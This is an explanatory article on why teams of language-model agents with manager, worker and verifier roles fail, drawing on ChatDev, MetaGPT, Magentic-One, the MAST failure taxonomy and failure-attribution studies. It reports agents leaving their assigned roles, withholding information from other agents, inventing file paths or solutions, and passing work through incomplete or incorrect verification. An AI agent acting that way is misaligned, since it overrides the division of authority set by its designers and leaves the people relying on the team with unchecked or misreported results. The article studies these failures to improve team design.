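# Why teams of language-model agents with manager, worker and verifier roles fail

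## How a team of role-playing language-model agents is built

A language-model agent team is software in which several copies of a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) exchange messages to finish a task together. One copy plans and hands out the work, others write code or search the web, and often another checks the result. Two well-known examples from 2023 are ChatDev, from Tsinghua University and partner institutions, and MetaGPT, from a group around the company DeepWisdom. Both imitate a small software company and give their agents matching job titles. Later teams browse the web, repair bugs in large bodies of code or operate everyday apps. These teams often fail, and researchers have read their transcripts to see how. A central question is whether managers and checkers made from the same kind of model as the workers make the team more reliable or only move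 the errors elsewhere.

### Agents and role prompts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines an agent by its prompt (its starting state), its conversation so far (its current state) and its ability to act on its surroundings, for instance with tools. In practice, an agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model the agent's instructions and the messages so far, and the model returns text. If the text contains a request to run a program or open a web page, the software carries it out, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop continues until a stopping condition is met.

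A role prompt is the standing text that tells an agent which job it holds and what it may do. Often nothing else distinguishes one member of the team from another. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, write the construction as a pair of equations, which with words in place of their symbols come to:

instructor = ρ(LLM, instructor prompt)
assistant = ρ(LLM, assistant prompt)

LLM stands for the large language model, and ρ for putting a prompt into the model's system message, the slot for standing instructions. Both lines use the same LLM, which was ChatGPT-3.5 throughout the experiments. Designers can mix models, but each configuration that Cemri and colleagues list in their collection of team transcripts uses a single model.

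The role prompts are also short. Cemri and colleagues reprint ChatDev's, and those for the programmer and the code reviewer are word for word the same except for the title and a sentence or two about the job. The programmer "can" write software in many languages, and the reviewer "can" help programmers assess code, fix bugs and propose improvements. Both prompts end by telling the model to write a response that solves the requested instruction. These lines change what the model writes (scores fell when Qian and colleagues removed the roles), but they add no facts. If the model produces a wrong castling rule for a chess program under the programmer's prompt, it will quite possibly accept the same rule under the reviewer's, since a different job title is unlikely to supply the correct one. This is an inference from how Qian and colleagues built the team, as they did not measure such shared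 errors.

### A chain of conversations

One task that Cemri and colleagues gave ChatDev was "Write me a two-player chess game playable in the terminal". ChatDev handles such requests using the waterfall model of software engineering, in which design comes first, then coding, then testing. Qian and colleagues divide these phases into five subtasks and assign two agents to each. One agent, the instructor, gives an instruction; the other, the assistant, proposes a solution, and they continue the exchange until they agree.

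According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), a later paper that builds on ChatDev, the chief executive officer (CEO) and the chief technology officer (CTO) hold the design conversation. For the chess game, they would settle details such as how players type their moves and how the board looks on screen. The framework also has roles for a chief product officer and a designer, which the original paper doesn't list. Next, the programmer writes a first version of the code. A separate completion sub-task then fills in any remaining placeholders, such as a function for the knight's moves that has a name but no code.

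Testing begins with a code review, in which the reviewer reads the program without running it and tells the programmer what to change. The program is then run, a tester examines what happens, and the error messages go back to the programmer. Qian and colleagues found that unimplemented functions made up 34.85% of the review discussions, and that a missing software module was the most frequent error in testing, at 45.76%. Any program can have these faults, whatever its purpose. A program can also get its particular task wrong without raising an error message, as when a chess game lets a bishop move like a rook.

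Within a phase, the agents work from the dialogue so far. Only the agreed solutions pass from one phase to the next, so the reviewer gets the code without the discussion that led to it. During completion, review and testing, the assistant may reverse roles and ask the instructor for a detail, such as the exact name of a missing library, before it answers. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination", from "hallucination", the usual word for model output that is fluent but wrong.

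A sub-task ends when the assistant signals agreement by beginning its reply with the word SOLUTION in angle brackets. It also ends after two code modifications that change nothing, or after ten rounds of conversation. Some such limit is necessary because agents can swap roles, repeat instructions or send fake replies, which Qian and colleagues wrote the prompts partly to prevent. But neither limit depends on whether the chess program is correct, and code that has stopped changing may still contain a fault that neither prompt leads the model to notice.

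ChatDev's own code fixes the order of the conversations, so no agent runs the project. The agent titled CEO is one of two agents that talk in the design phase.

### Documents in place of chat

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) thought free conversation between agents was a weak point. They compared it to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little with every retelling. To address this, they wrote standard operating procedures into the prompts, modeled on the written rules that set who produces which document in a company and in what form. They also arranged the agents as an assembly line.

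The chess request would go first to a product manager, who turns it into a requirements document with user stories, such as a player wanting the program to reject illegal moves. An architect uses this document to produce a list of files, the data structures and a diagram of which part calls which. A project manager breaks the design into tasks, engineers write the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests for it. All documents go into a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs. The architect, for example, follows the requirements and can ignore the test reports. An agent starts work only when everything it depends on has arrived.

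The engineer also tests its own code. It writes and runs unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of code. If it finds an error, it goes back to the requirements and the design before trying again, up to three times. Hong and colleagues added this loop because they had found, as early as 2023, that having a model read the code was not enough of a check. The review step in their first versions had missed errors, which they attributed to hallucination. Running the code raised the pass rate by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. It also cut the average number of corrections people had to make by hand on larger projects from 2.25 to 0.83.

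A fixed format also doesn't guarantee that the documents follow the user's request. In the worked example in the appendix of Hong and colleagues, a user asks for an app to draw images with. The requirements document instead describes a colour meter, a tool that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The architect's document also plans a colour meter, and its entry under open questions is "The requirement is clear to me." Hong and colleagues may well have combined two different runs, because the diagram captions still refer to a "Drawing App". Either way, each document is well formed, and the error can be found only by comparing them with the user's original sentence.

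Cemri and colleagues describe the MetaGPT they studied as having agents such as a coder and a verifier, and a chess transcript they print comes from an agent labeled "SimpleCoder". That team looks smaller than the original five-role team, so failure counts for "MetaGPT" may not apply to the original.

Each of the two founding papers reported that its own system outperformed the other, but they used different tasks and measures. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. Hong and colleagues had people grade seven software projects from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless), and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 to ChatDev's 2.25. The overall quality score in *ChatDev* multiplies the share of programs without placeholders, the share that run, and a measure of similarity between the request and the code, so a chess game with the wrong rules could still score well.

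MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9% of the HumanEval exercises at the first attempt, which Hong and colleagues compared with the 67% OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone. In their appendix, however, GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2% when a script extracted the code from its answers, which makes the team's gain much smaller. These results are from 2023 models and are a poor guide to how a current team would score.

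### One manager in the middle

A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. ChatDev and MetaGPT both arrange their agents in a line. The main alternative is a star, in which one manager agent talks to several specialists. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this arrangement "centralized" and compares it experimentally with independent, decentralized and hybrid teams.

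Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built at Microsoft Research, is a detailed example of a star arrangement. Its manager, the Orchestrator, directs a WebSurfer that operates a browser, a FileSurfer that reads files, a Coder that writes programs and a ComputerTerminal that runs them. The ComputerTerminal makes no calls to a language model, so it is a tool by the definition above, though its developers call it an agent.

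The Orchestrator works in two nested loops. In the outer loop it draws up a "task ledger": the facts it has, the facts to look up or work out, some educated guesses, and a plan that assigns steps to the specialists. In the inner loop it fills in a "progress ledger" before every step by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team going in circles?
- Is it making progress?
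- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent's instruction be?

For the chess game, the Orchestrator would have the Coder write the program and the ComputerTerminal run it, then send any errors back to the Coder. A counter goes up whenever the answers show a loop or a standstill. Once it exceeds two, the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop, reflects on what went wrong and revises the plan, and all agents clear their histories. The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or when the run reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then gives its final answer or its best guess. None of the five agents has checking as its sole job, so the manager does much of the verifying when it answers the first question. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a later system that keeps both the Orchestrator and the progress ledger.

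Fourney and colleagues reported that Magentic-One completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 32.8% in WebArena, a test of web browsing. These results were statistically comparable to those of the best systems in late 2024.

Cemri and colleagues built their own star-shaped team to study, with a supervisor agent that talks to worker agents one at a time. The team works in AppWorld, a simulated environment. *Position* (2026) describes it as containing nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with 457 commands that a program can call. Each worker handles one app and has only that app's documentation. The supervisor receives the task and holds the user's details, including passwords. If the task is to give five stars to every song in the user's Spotify playlists, the Spotify agent has the instructions for rating songs and the supervisor has the login. Neither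 can finish alone, so they have to get what they lack through conversation, with no predefined workflow to fall back on if they don't ask the right question.

HyperAgent, a team of agents for repairing software, also puts a planner at the centre. The Planner sends jobs to a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that reproduces the reported bug and tests the repair. Each message has separate fields for background and the request. Jobs wait in queues, so several Navigators can search different parts of a large program at once. The Executor is the verifier, and the Planner depends on its report to learn whether the repair worked.

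### What the designers expected from roles

The simplest reason to give agents separate roles is division of labour. Hong and colleagues argue that clear specialization lets a team break complex work into smaller, more specific tasks. For Fourney and colleagues, it also helps the programmers who maintain the system, since they can add or remove a specialist without rewriting the rest. It may also make the manager's choices easier. The manager, called the Orchestrator, picks among four specialists, whereas a lone agent would have to choose among dozens of possible actions. If it picks the WebSurfer, that agent then chooses among clicks and scrolls. Fourney and colleagues compare this arrangement to telephone support, where the expert knows what to do but has to rely on someone else's hands and eyes.

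Separate contexts are meant to keep each agent focused on its own part of the task. ChatDev passes on solutions without the conversation that produced them, so that later agents are not overloaded with text, and MetaGPT uses subscriptions for the same purpose. *HyperAgent* (2024) gives cost as a further motive. Its Planner does the advanced reasoning, while other agents do simpler but bulkier work such as searching, which keeps redundant material out of the Planner's context. With separate contexts, every handover has to contain what the next agent will need. In the AppWorld team, for example, an agent cannot use a password that the supervisor fails to mention.

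Of the benefits hoped for from separate roles, independent checking matters most for reliability. Hong and colleagues expected agents with "human-like domain expertise" to verify intermediate results and so reduce errors. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the programmer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programmer gets a rule of chess wrong in 10% of programs and the reviewer misses 20% of wrong rules in general. If their errors are independent, only 2% of programs leave the team with a wrong rule. But if both are the same model, the reviewer is likely to miss the same rules that the programmer gets wrong. If it missed 80% of them, 8% of programs would still have a wrong rule, only slightly fewer than the 10% without review.

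A different prompt and a fresh context may still help. Running the code also helps because the result comes from outside the model, though in MetaGPT the model also writes the tests. The design documents don't show how much of this benefit the added agents provide in practice. Finding out requires traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did in each run. Cemri and colleagues derived MAST, their taxonomy of team failures, by reading such traces.

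## How researchers found and counted the failures

### Building the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces and no list of failures to look for. The traces came from ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, their own AppWorld team and MathChat, in which a student agent and an assistant agent solve mathematics problems together. MathChat runs on AG2, a general toolkit for building agent teams. Six experts read the traces using grounded theory, a method from sociology. The reader writes a short description beside each piece of faulty behaviour, compares it with earlier descriptions and groups similar ones into categories. The reading stops when new traces show no new kinds of failure. Starting without categories makes researchers less likely to find only the failures they expected.

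The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. If the six divided the traces evenly, they spent roughly 50 minutes on each. They are unlikely to have read every line carefully, so they may have missed failures that leave little sign in the text, such as an agent leaving out a fact.

The definitions also had to be clear enough for different people to apply them in the same way. Three annotators independently labelled five randomly chosen traces, discussed where they differed, and then changed, merged or removed definitions. They did this three times, for 15 traces in all, and spent about ten hours on the discussions alone. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

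κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who marked almost nothing would agree most of the time.

To label many more traces, Cemri and colleagues used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it each trace with the definitions and some labelled examples, and had it mark which modes occurred. Its labels matched the experts' in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures people had marked (a recall of 0.77), and about one in six of its marks was wrong (a precision of 0.83). Without the examples, recall was only 0.62 and kappa 0.58.

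The 94% accuracy is high partly because the experts left most of the possible labels unmarked. The accuracy, recall and precision imply that they marked only about 16%, so an annotator that never marked anything would have been right about 84% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is about 74%, and (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) gives the reported kappa of 0.77.

Cemri and colleagues used the automated annotator, which cost about $1.80 per trace on average, to expand the collection to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. They added Magentic-One and OpenManus, an open-source team for general tasks. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on these two frameworks, even though neither had been used to write the definitions. People labelled 210 of the traces, 30 from each framework, and o1 alone labelled the other 1,432.

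### The 14 failure modes

MAST sorts its failure modes into three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The shares below cover the whole collection.

| Category | Failure mode | What the annotator looks for | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | The work breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
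| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
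| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent fails to pass on something others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its reasoning calls for | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Work ends before the goal has been met | 6.2% |
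| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but fails to validate the result properly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not runs. A run can carry several labels. In the groups of runs for which Cemri and colleagues give counts, the averages range from about one to about eight labels per run. If the overall average were three, step repetition, which makes up 15.7% of labels, would occur in nearly half of all runs.

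The most common failure is repeating steps already completed, followed by taking an action that doesn't match the agent's reasoning and failing to recognise that the task is done. A single agent can make all three errors. Ignoring another agent's input (1.9% of labels) and withholding information from another agent both require a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of labels. Role violations are also rare, at 1.5%.

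Teamwork may still cause many of the failures. Splitting a task among agents might make each agent more likely to repeat steps, for instance because it can't see that another has already done the work. Testing this would require labeling runs by a single agent on the same tasks, but the collection contains only runs by teams. An infrequent type of failure can also do serious harm, since one ignored objection can ruin a program.

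### What the counts can support

A label marks faulty behaviour, and the team may still complete the task. For 30 ChatDev runs and 30 MetaGPT runs, Cemri and colleagues compared the labels on successes and failures, without telling the automated annotator which runs had succeeded. They published percentages. The ChatDev figures are all multiples of 10% for successes and 5% for failures, which implies just 10 successful runs and 20 failed ones. The MetaGPT figures imply 12 and 18. Converted back into runs, some of the results are:

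| Failure mode | ChatDev, 10 successes | ChatDev, 20 failures | MetaGPT, 12 successes | MetaGPT, 18 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| No or incomplete verification | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Disobey task specification | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some runs succeeded despite faulty checking. A careless reviewer does no harm if the programmer's code is already correct. Failed runs averaged about 1.3 labels each, only slightly more than successful runs, which averaged just over one.

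The numbers are too small to support another conclusion Cemri and colleagues draw, that some failures are more "fatal" than others. They base it on the finding that not recognising the end and withholding information appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. Failure to recognise the end occurred in four of the 60 runs, all of which failed. But 38 of the 60 runs failed overall, so four labels assigned at random would all land in failed runs about 15% of the time. The evidence on withholding information comes from two runs.

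The agreement study is also small. At three labels per trace, its 15 traces would contain about 45 labels, and a mode with a 1.5% share would appear less than once on average. The kappa of 0.88 is therefore good evidence of agreement on common modes such as step repetition, but very weak evidence of agreement on role violation, ignored input or withholding. The annotators had also spent hours settling the definitions with each other, so people who had only read the definitions might agree less.

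The choice of models also affects the shares. About three quarters of the runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Another 200 runs, an eighth of the total, used CodeLlama-7b, a small coding model from 2023. These runs received 1,381 labels, or almost seven each. If the whole collection averages three labels per run, they account for more than a quarter of all labels.

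Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures, because many come from how designers organise the team. They raised ChatDev's success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points by changing its design while keeping the same model. But changing only the model also made a large difference. On the same programming tasks in the same two frameworks, 200 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had 506 failure labels, 63% fewer than the runs with CodeLlama, an older and smaller model. Calling a category "system design issues" can obscure the model's role, because a stronger model may not produce the same failures.

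Comparisons between frameworks are harder to interpret because the frameworks did different work. ChatDev, MetaGPT and OpenManus wrote small programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku, which Cemri and colleagues had chosen to be fairly easy. HyperAgent repaired bugs in real software, and Magentic-One answered questions from GAIA. Failures also vary with the task when the team stays the same. When Cemri and colleagues ran AG2 with GPT-4o, system-design failures averaged 0.53 per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. They warn that their profiles of the individual systems are not a ranking.

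The overall shares also weight some frameworks much more heavily than others. Of the 1,642 runs, 597 come from MathChat, which in its standard form has neither a manager nor a dedicated verifier. HyperAgent, OpenManus and the AppWorld team account for 30 each. The table of failure modes is therefore a poor estimate of how often teams with a central manager fail in each way.

Finally, a label often describes a symptom rather than its cause. Suppose an app agent in the AppWorld team tries to log in without the password. The supervisor may have withheld it, the app agent may have ignored it, or the message may have dropped out of the app agent's history. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can look alike and have separate modes for them, but some pairs of modes still tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63. They caution that an automated annotator may confuse such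 modes. Disobeying the task specification can likewise result from an unclear request, a badly designed workflow or a model that follows instructions poorly, and each cause needs a different fix.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

MAST's labels apply to whole runs, but a developer who wants to repair a team needs to know where the run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to identify the agent and the step responsible. They called an error "decisive" if the failed run would have succeeded had that one action been correct, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. If a run had several decisive errors, they attributed the failure to the earliest.

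The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams. One team is Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the other 126 to suit particular questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. They judged by reading whether correcting an error would have made the run succeed, since the procedure didn't include correcting the error and running the team again.

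Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They tried showing a model the whole trace at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the trace that contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the Magentic-One runs, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not accurate enough to be useful in practice.

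Later methods have done better, especially on short traces. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first has a model list all the small deviations in a trace and graph which steps depended on which. It then estimates how correcting each step likely to be at fault would change the outcome. Averaged over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method found the annotated step in 44.79% of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 32.28% for the best earlier method tested. On the Magentic-One runs, the figures were 20.69% and 16.67%. Those traces average about 52 steps, compared with about nine in the other group, so length is probably part of the difficulty. The full method also took about 300 seconds per trace, compared with 15 seconds for showing a model the whole trace at once.

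One of the traces shows why it is hard to say which step caused a failure. The team had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the Orchestrator, which manages the team, passed them on without checking. At step 12, an assistant agent made up a solution from them, and the team answered "k" when the missing character was a backtick. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to step 12 because, they argue, correcting either earlier step would have helped but not fully repaired the run. Someone designing a better team could still reasonably start by improving the search, having the Orchestrator check what it receives, or instructing the assistant to say when it lacks information.

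Experts disagree about such cases. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One reason is that people have different ideas of what the team should have done. An expert who expects the team to search the web first will mark an early attempt to write code as a mistake, while another will accept it. For the dataset in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators first worked separately, and their agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

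In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at this work than earlier scores suggested. The models did well when the researchers sampled several answers from each and accepted any step that an expert had marked for similar reasons. The researchers attribute the low scores mostly to benchmarks that accept only one answer.

That can't be the whole explanation. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) made successful runs fail by inserting errors, so they knew where the main error was. GPT-5.1 still named the right step in fewer than 4% of 303 traces with either of the two simple methods they borrowed from Zhang and colleagues. With Bi and colleagues' own method, which checks a structured version of the trace for particular kinds of failure, it reached about 31%. They had inserted the same kinds of failure that their method looks for, which probably helped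 it but doesn't explain why the simple methods did so badly.

A newer model also wasn't consistently better. GPT-5.1 found the annotated step in 24% of cases and GPT-4o in 17% when they went through the Magentic-One runs step by step without being given the correct answer. On the traces with inserted errors, GPT-5.1 did worse, at 1.3% against GPT-4o's 8.9%. Bi and colleagues looked at some of GPT-5.1's supposed mistakes on Who&When and found that the model had often picked a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the failed final check. Exact step accuracy counts these answers as wrong.

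The problem is in some ways harder for a manager agent supervising a live team. The methods above start from a run known to have failed, and Wang and colleagues' method also uses the correct answer. A manager has neither piece of information, and it has to decide while the team is still working.

### Critical errors and errors that a team absorbs

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) assigns each failed run one "critical failure", the first error from which the agents do not recover. Three annotators marked every point at which the agents stopped making progress towards a correct result, then picked the critical one and assigned it to one of nine categories. In 44 failed runs by Magentic-One, they marked 295 failures, of which 44 were critical.

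Considering whether a team recovers from an error changes which step gets the blame. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When label points to a failure that the Orchestrator soon got around by switching from the WebSurfer to the FileSurfer. Barke and colleagues instead mark a later error, when an agent made up a file path and the run became unrecoverable.

Their benchmark has 170 failed runs, including some by single agents. The most common critical failure was misreading a tool's output (52 runs), and the second was not following instructions or the agreed plan (41 runs). MAST has no mode specifically for misread results, so an annotator using it would have to put such an error under a broader mode.

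Barke and colleagues also ran their automated tool on 1,022 traces from the MAST collection. Failure to follow the plan was the most common cause, and the tool gave 7.6% of traces a label with no counterpart in MAST, such as an invalid tool call or a broken connection. These results are only approximate, because the tool's category matched the human annotators' 59% of the time on 45 runs drawn mostly from the same collection.

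*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) counts "implicit failures" in both successful and failed runs. These are local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, and other studies tend to set them aside. Across 1,828 runs, at least one such error occurred in 54.3% of successes and 75.2% of failures. The gap partly reflects the mix of systems. HyperAgent, for example, contributed no successful runs and 223 failed runs with many errors.

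A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the failures. Two people checked 73 of its labels. Both accepted 64, and no label was rejected by both. They also found 21 errors that the model had missed, but both noticed only five of these. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher, and people again disagreed about what counts as a separate error.

Huang and colleagues also recorded what happened after each of the 3,044 errors:

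| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| It was trivial, or had no real effect | 36.6% |
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way to proceed | 14.3% |
| A manager agent redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent, not a manager, repaired it | 1.4% |
| It stayed in the work and later steps built on it | 17.6% |

Agents repaired their own errors about three times as often as a manager or colleague did. This doesn't prove that managers and verifiers are ineffective, because they can only repair what the first agent has left. Still, more errors went unrepaired than other agents caught. These figures depend heavily on HyperAgent and a web-browsing system called WebWalker, which together produced 62% of the errors.

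Huang and colleagues actually made the kind of corrections that the annotators of Who&When had only imagined. They restored a run to the point of an error, replaced the faulty step with a correction and let the team continue. For comparison, they restarted runs from the same point without correcting anything. When MetaGPT answered multiple-choice exam questions, 47% of its failed runs succeeded after a correction, compared with 1% without one. Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven combinations of team and task, but made no clear difference in the other three, including Magentic-One on GAIA.

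Results from both the corrected and uncorrected runs complicate the idea of a decisive error. Many of the repaired errors were supposedly not decisive, yet repairing them often turned failure into success. On a set of school mathematics problems, 42% of MathChat's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Such runs may have failed largely because of chance variation in the model's output, but a reader who looks for one responsible step will still find one. The gains from correction may also be somewhat inflated because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and a stronger model's correction of one step on an exam question can come close to supplying the answer.

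Neither study shows how teams built from newer models fail. Barke and colleagues took 89 of their 170 runs from Who&When and MAST, and another 39 came from an agent running on GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues took 1,048 of their runs from MAST, and most of the rest used GPT-4o-mini. The newer models served mainly as judges, except in the replay experiment, where Huang and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to generate new runs for teams with too few successes or failures.

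The studies, mostly of older models, show that a run can contain several errors and that many of them don't decide its outcome. The most common error differs between studies. It is step repetition in MAST, misread tool output in Barke and colleagues' benchmark, and failed tool use in Huang and colleagues', at 24.5%. Much of this difference probably comes from what each study counts. A failed tool call usually produces an error message, so an agent can notice it and try something else. Such failures will therefore appear often in a count of all errors, but seldom in a count of the errors that ended runs. Barke and colleagues found invalid tool calls and system failures to be critical in only nine of 170 runs. A misread result produces no error message, and the agents that receive it have little reason to check it.

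## When an agent leaves its assigned role

Role violations make up only 1.5% of the labels in the MAST collection. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, found them in 43% of the tasks they gave to ChatDev with a small model. The gap is partly because the two groups of researchers used different models and partly because they defined violations differently.

Role drift means that an agent acts outside its assigned role. The MAST mode "disobey role specification" describes it as failing to keep to the role's responsibilities and constraints, which can lead to one agent behaving like another. That covers three rather different behaviours:

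- An agent takes a decision that belongs to another role, as when a programmer declares the chess game finished without asking anyone.
- An agent does another role's work, as when a reviewer rewrites the bishop's moves instead of telling the programmer what is wrong with them.
- An agent neglects its own duty, as when a reviewer approves the game without reading the code.

Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define role drift as a single message that breaches the sending agent's "role contract". Their examples include a verifier that starts planning and an executor that makes a change nobody approved. They point out that such a message can look reasonable by itself, so an annotator has to know who sent it to see the problem.

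Neglect is easy to miss in the MAST counts because it also fits other failure modes. An annotator will probably mark a skipped review as "no or incomplete verification", and a manager ignoring a report as "ignored other agent's input". The 1.5% therefore probably consists mostly of cases where an agent did more than its role allowed.

Agents can also get a task wrong without leaving their roles. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, without a fixed word bank. The agents disobeyed the task specification and wrote a program that used a fixed list. In a MathChat run, the user asked how much a man had spent at a market. The agents correctly calculated $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and answered $5,500, an example of task derailment.

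### The product officer and the navigator

In ChatDev's design phase, the chief product officer discusses the user's requirements with the CEO. Cemri and colleagues saw runs in which the product officer ended this discussion without the CEO's agreement and before the two had dealt with all the constraints. They classed this as a role violation because the decision belonged to the CEO, as the superior. It can also affect later phases, because although the programmer's prompt includes the customer's original task, the only part of the discussion passed on is the agreed solution. Later agents then have to work out for themselves any constraint left open.

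It is less clear which rule the product officer broke. It may have been one that is familiar from real companies but that nobody had written into the software. Cemri and colleagues also say that ChatDev lets either agent end a conversation with a set marker. The original prompt describes the CEO as a "leader, manager, and executor" but doesn't give it the final say. They gave the CEO authority to end conversations only in a later prompt, as part of a revision that raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points.

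In the other trace, HyperAgent was trying to fix a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, where sliders and buttons on a chart had stopped responding. The Navigator's job was to find the relevant code, but in its working notes it also devised a workaround, with example code that redraws the chart whenever the slider moves. Its message to the Planner then contained only the existing code for the slider and the button. Cemri and colleagues labeled the run as both role violation and information withholding.

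Devising the workaround probably did little harm. If the Navigator had passed it on, the Planner could have had it tested and, if it failed, dropped it. Because the Navigator withheld it, the team gained nothing from the extra work. It is unknown whether the workaround would have fixed the bug, and the run had other problems, including a test result that the Executor itself described as "just an example".

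It is also unclear whether the Navigator left its role at all. According to *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), which describes a replacement for this agent, the Navigator's prompt tells it to find all information relevant to the Planner's query and sets no further division of labour. A possible fix could well count as relevant information, in which case devising the workaround was part of the Navigator's job and its failure was leaving the workaround out. The replacement agent's prompt lists analysis, diagnosis and the design of fixes as out of scope, so devising a workaround would clearly violate it.

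A third trace shows how much the classification of a failure depends on the annotator. HyperAgent was repairing pylint, a tool that checks Python code, because it printed a long technical error where users needed a short message. The Navigator wrote the code for a fix but sent the Planner only the function's location and contents. The Planner replied that the team should now investigate how to make the message friendlier, which the Navigator had just done. This is almost the same behaviour as in the matplotlib run, yet Cemri and colleagues present it as an example of "reasoning-action mismatch", a label about nine times as common as role violation.

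### How often agents drift

Cemri and colleagues ran two models in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, with 100 runs for each combination. Their automated annotator marked role violations in this many runs:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 45 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 | 1 |

Changing the model removed more than 90% of the role violations in each framework. Other failures fell less. In ChatDev, for example, step repetition fell only from 97 runs to 96. Role drift therefore seems to depend on the model more than most failures do. CodeLlama also did badly at nearly everything, averaging eight different failure modes per ChatDev run. It produced 57 of the role violations in the whole MAST collection, which contains about 74 if it averages three labels per run.

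The framework also mattered, at least with CodeLlama. With Qwen, chance could easily produce a difference of four against one. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures help keep agents to their specifications. This is plausible, because an architect that has to fill in a list of files and a diagram has less room to start coding than an agent in an open conversation, and an agent that hands over a document has no discussion to close early.

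With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MetaGPT's procedures, because MetaGPT also has different roles and prompts, and its agents converse less, which gives them fewer opportunities to drift. A better test would add MetaGPT's document formats to ChatDev and change nothing else.

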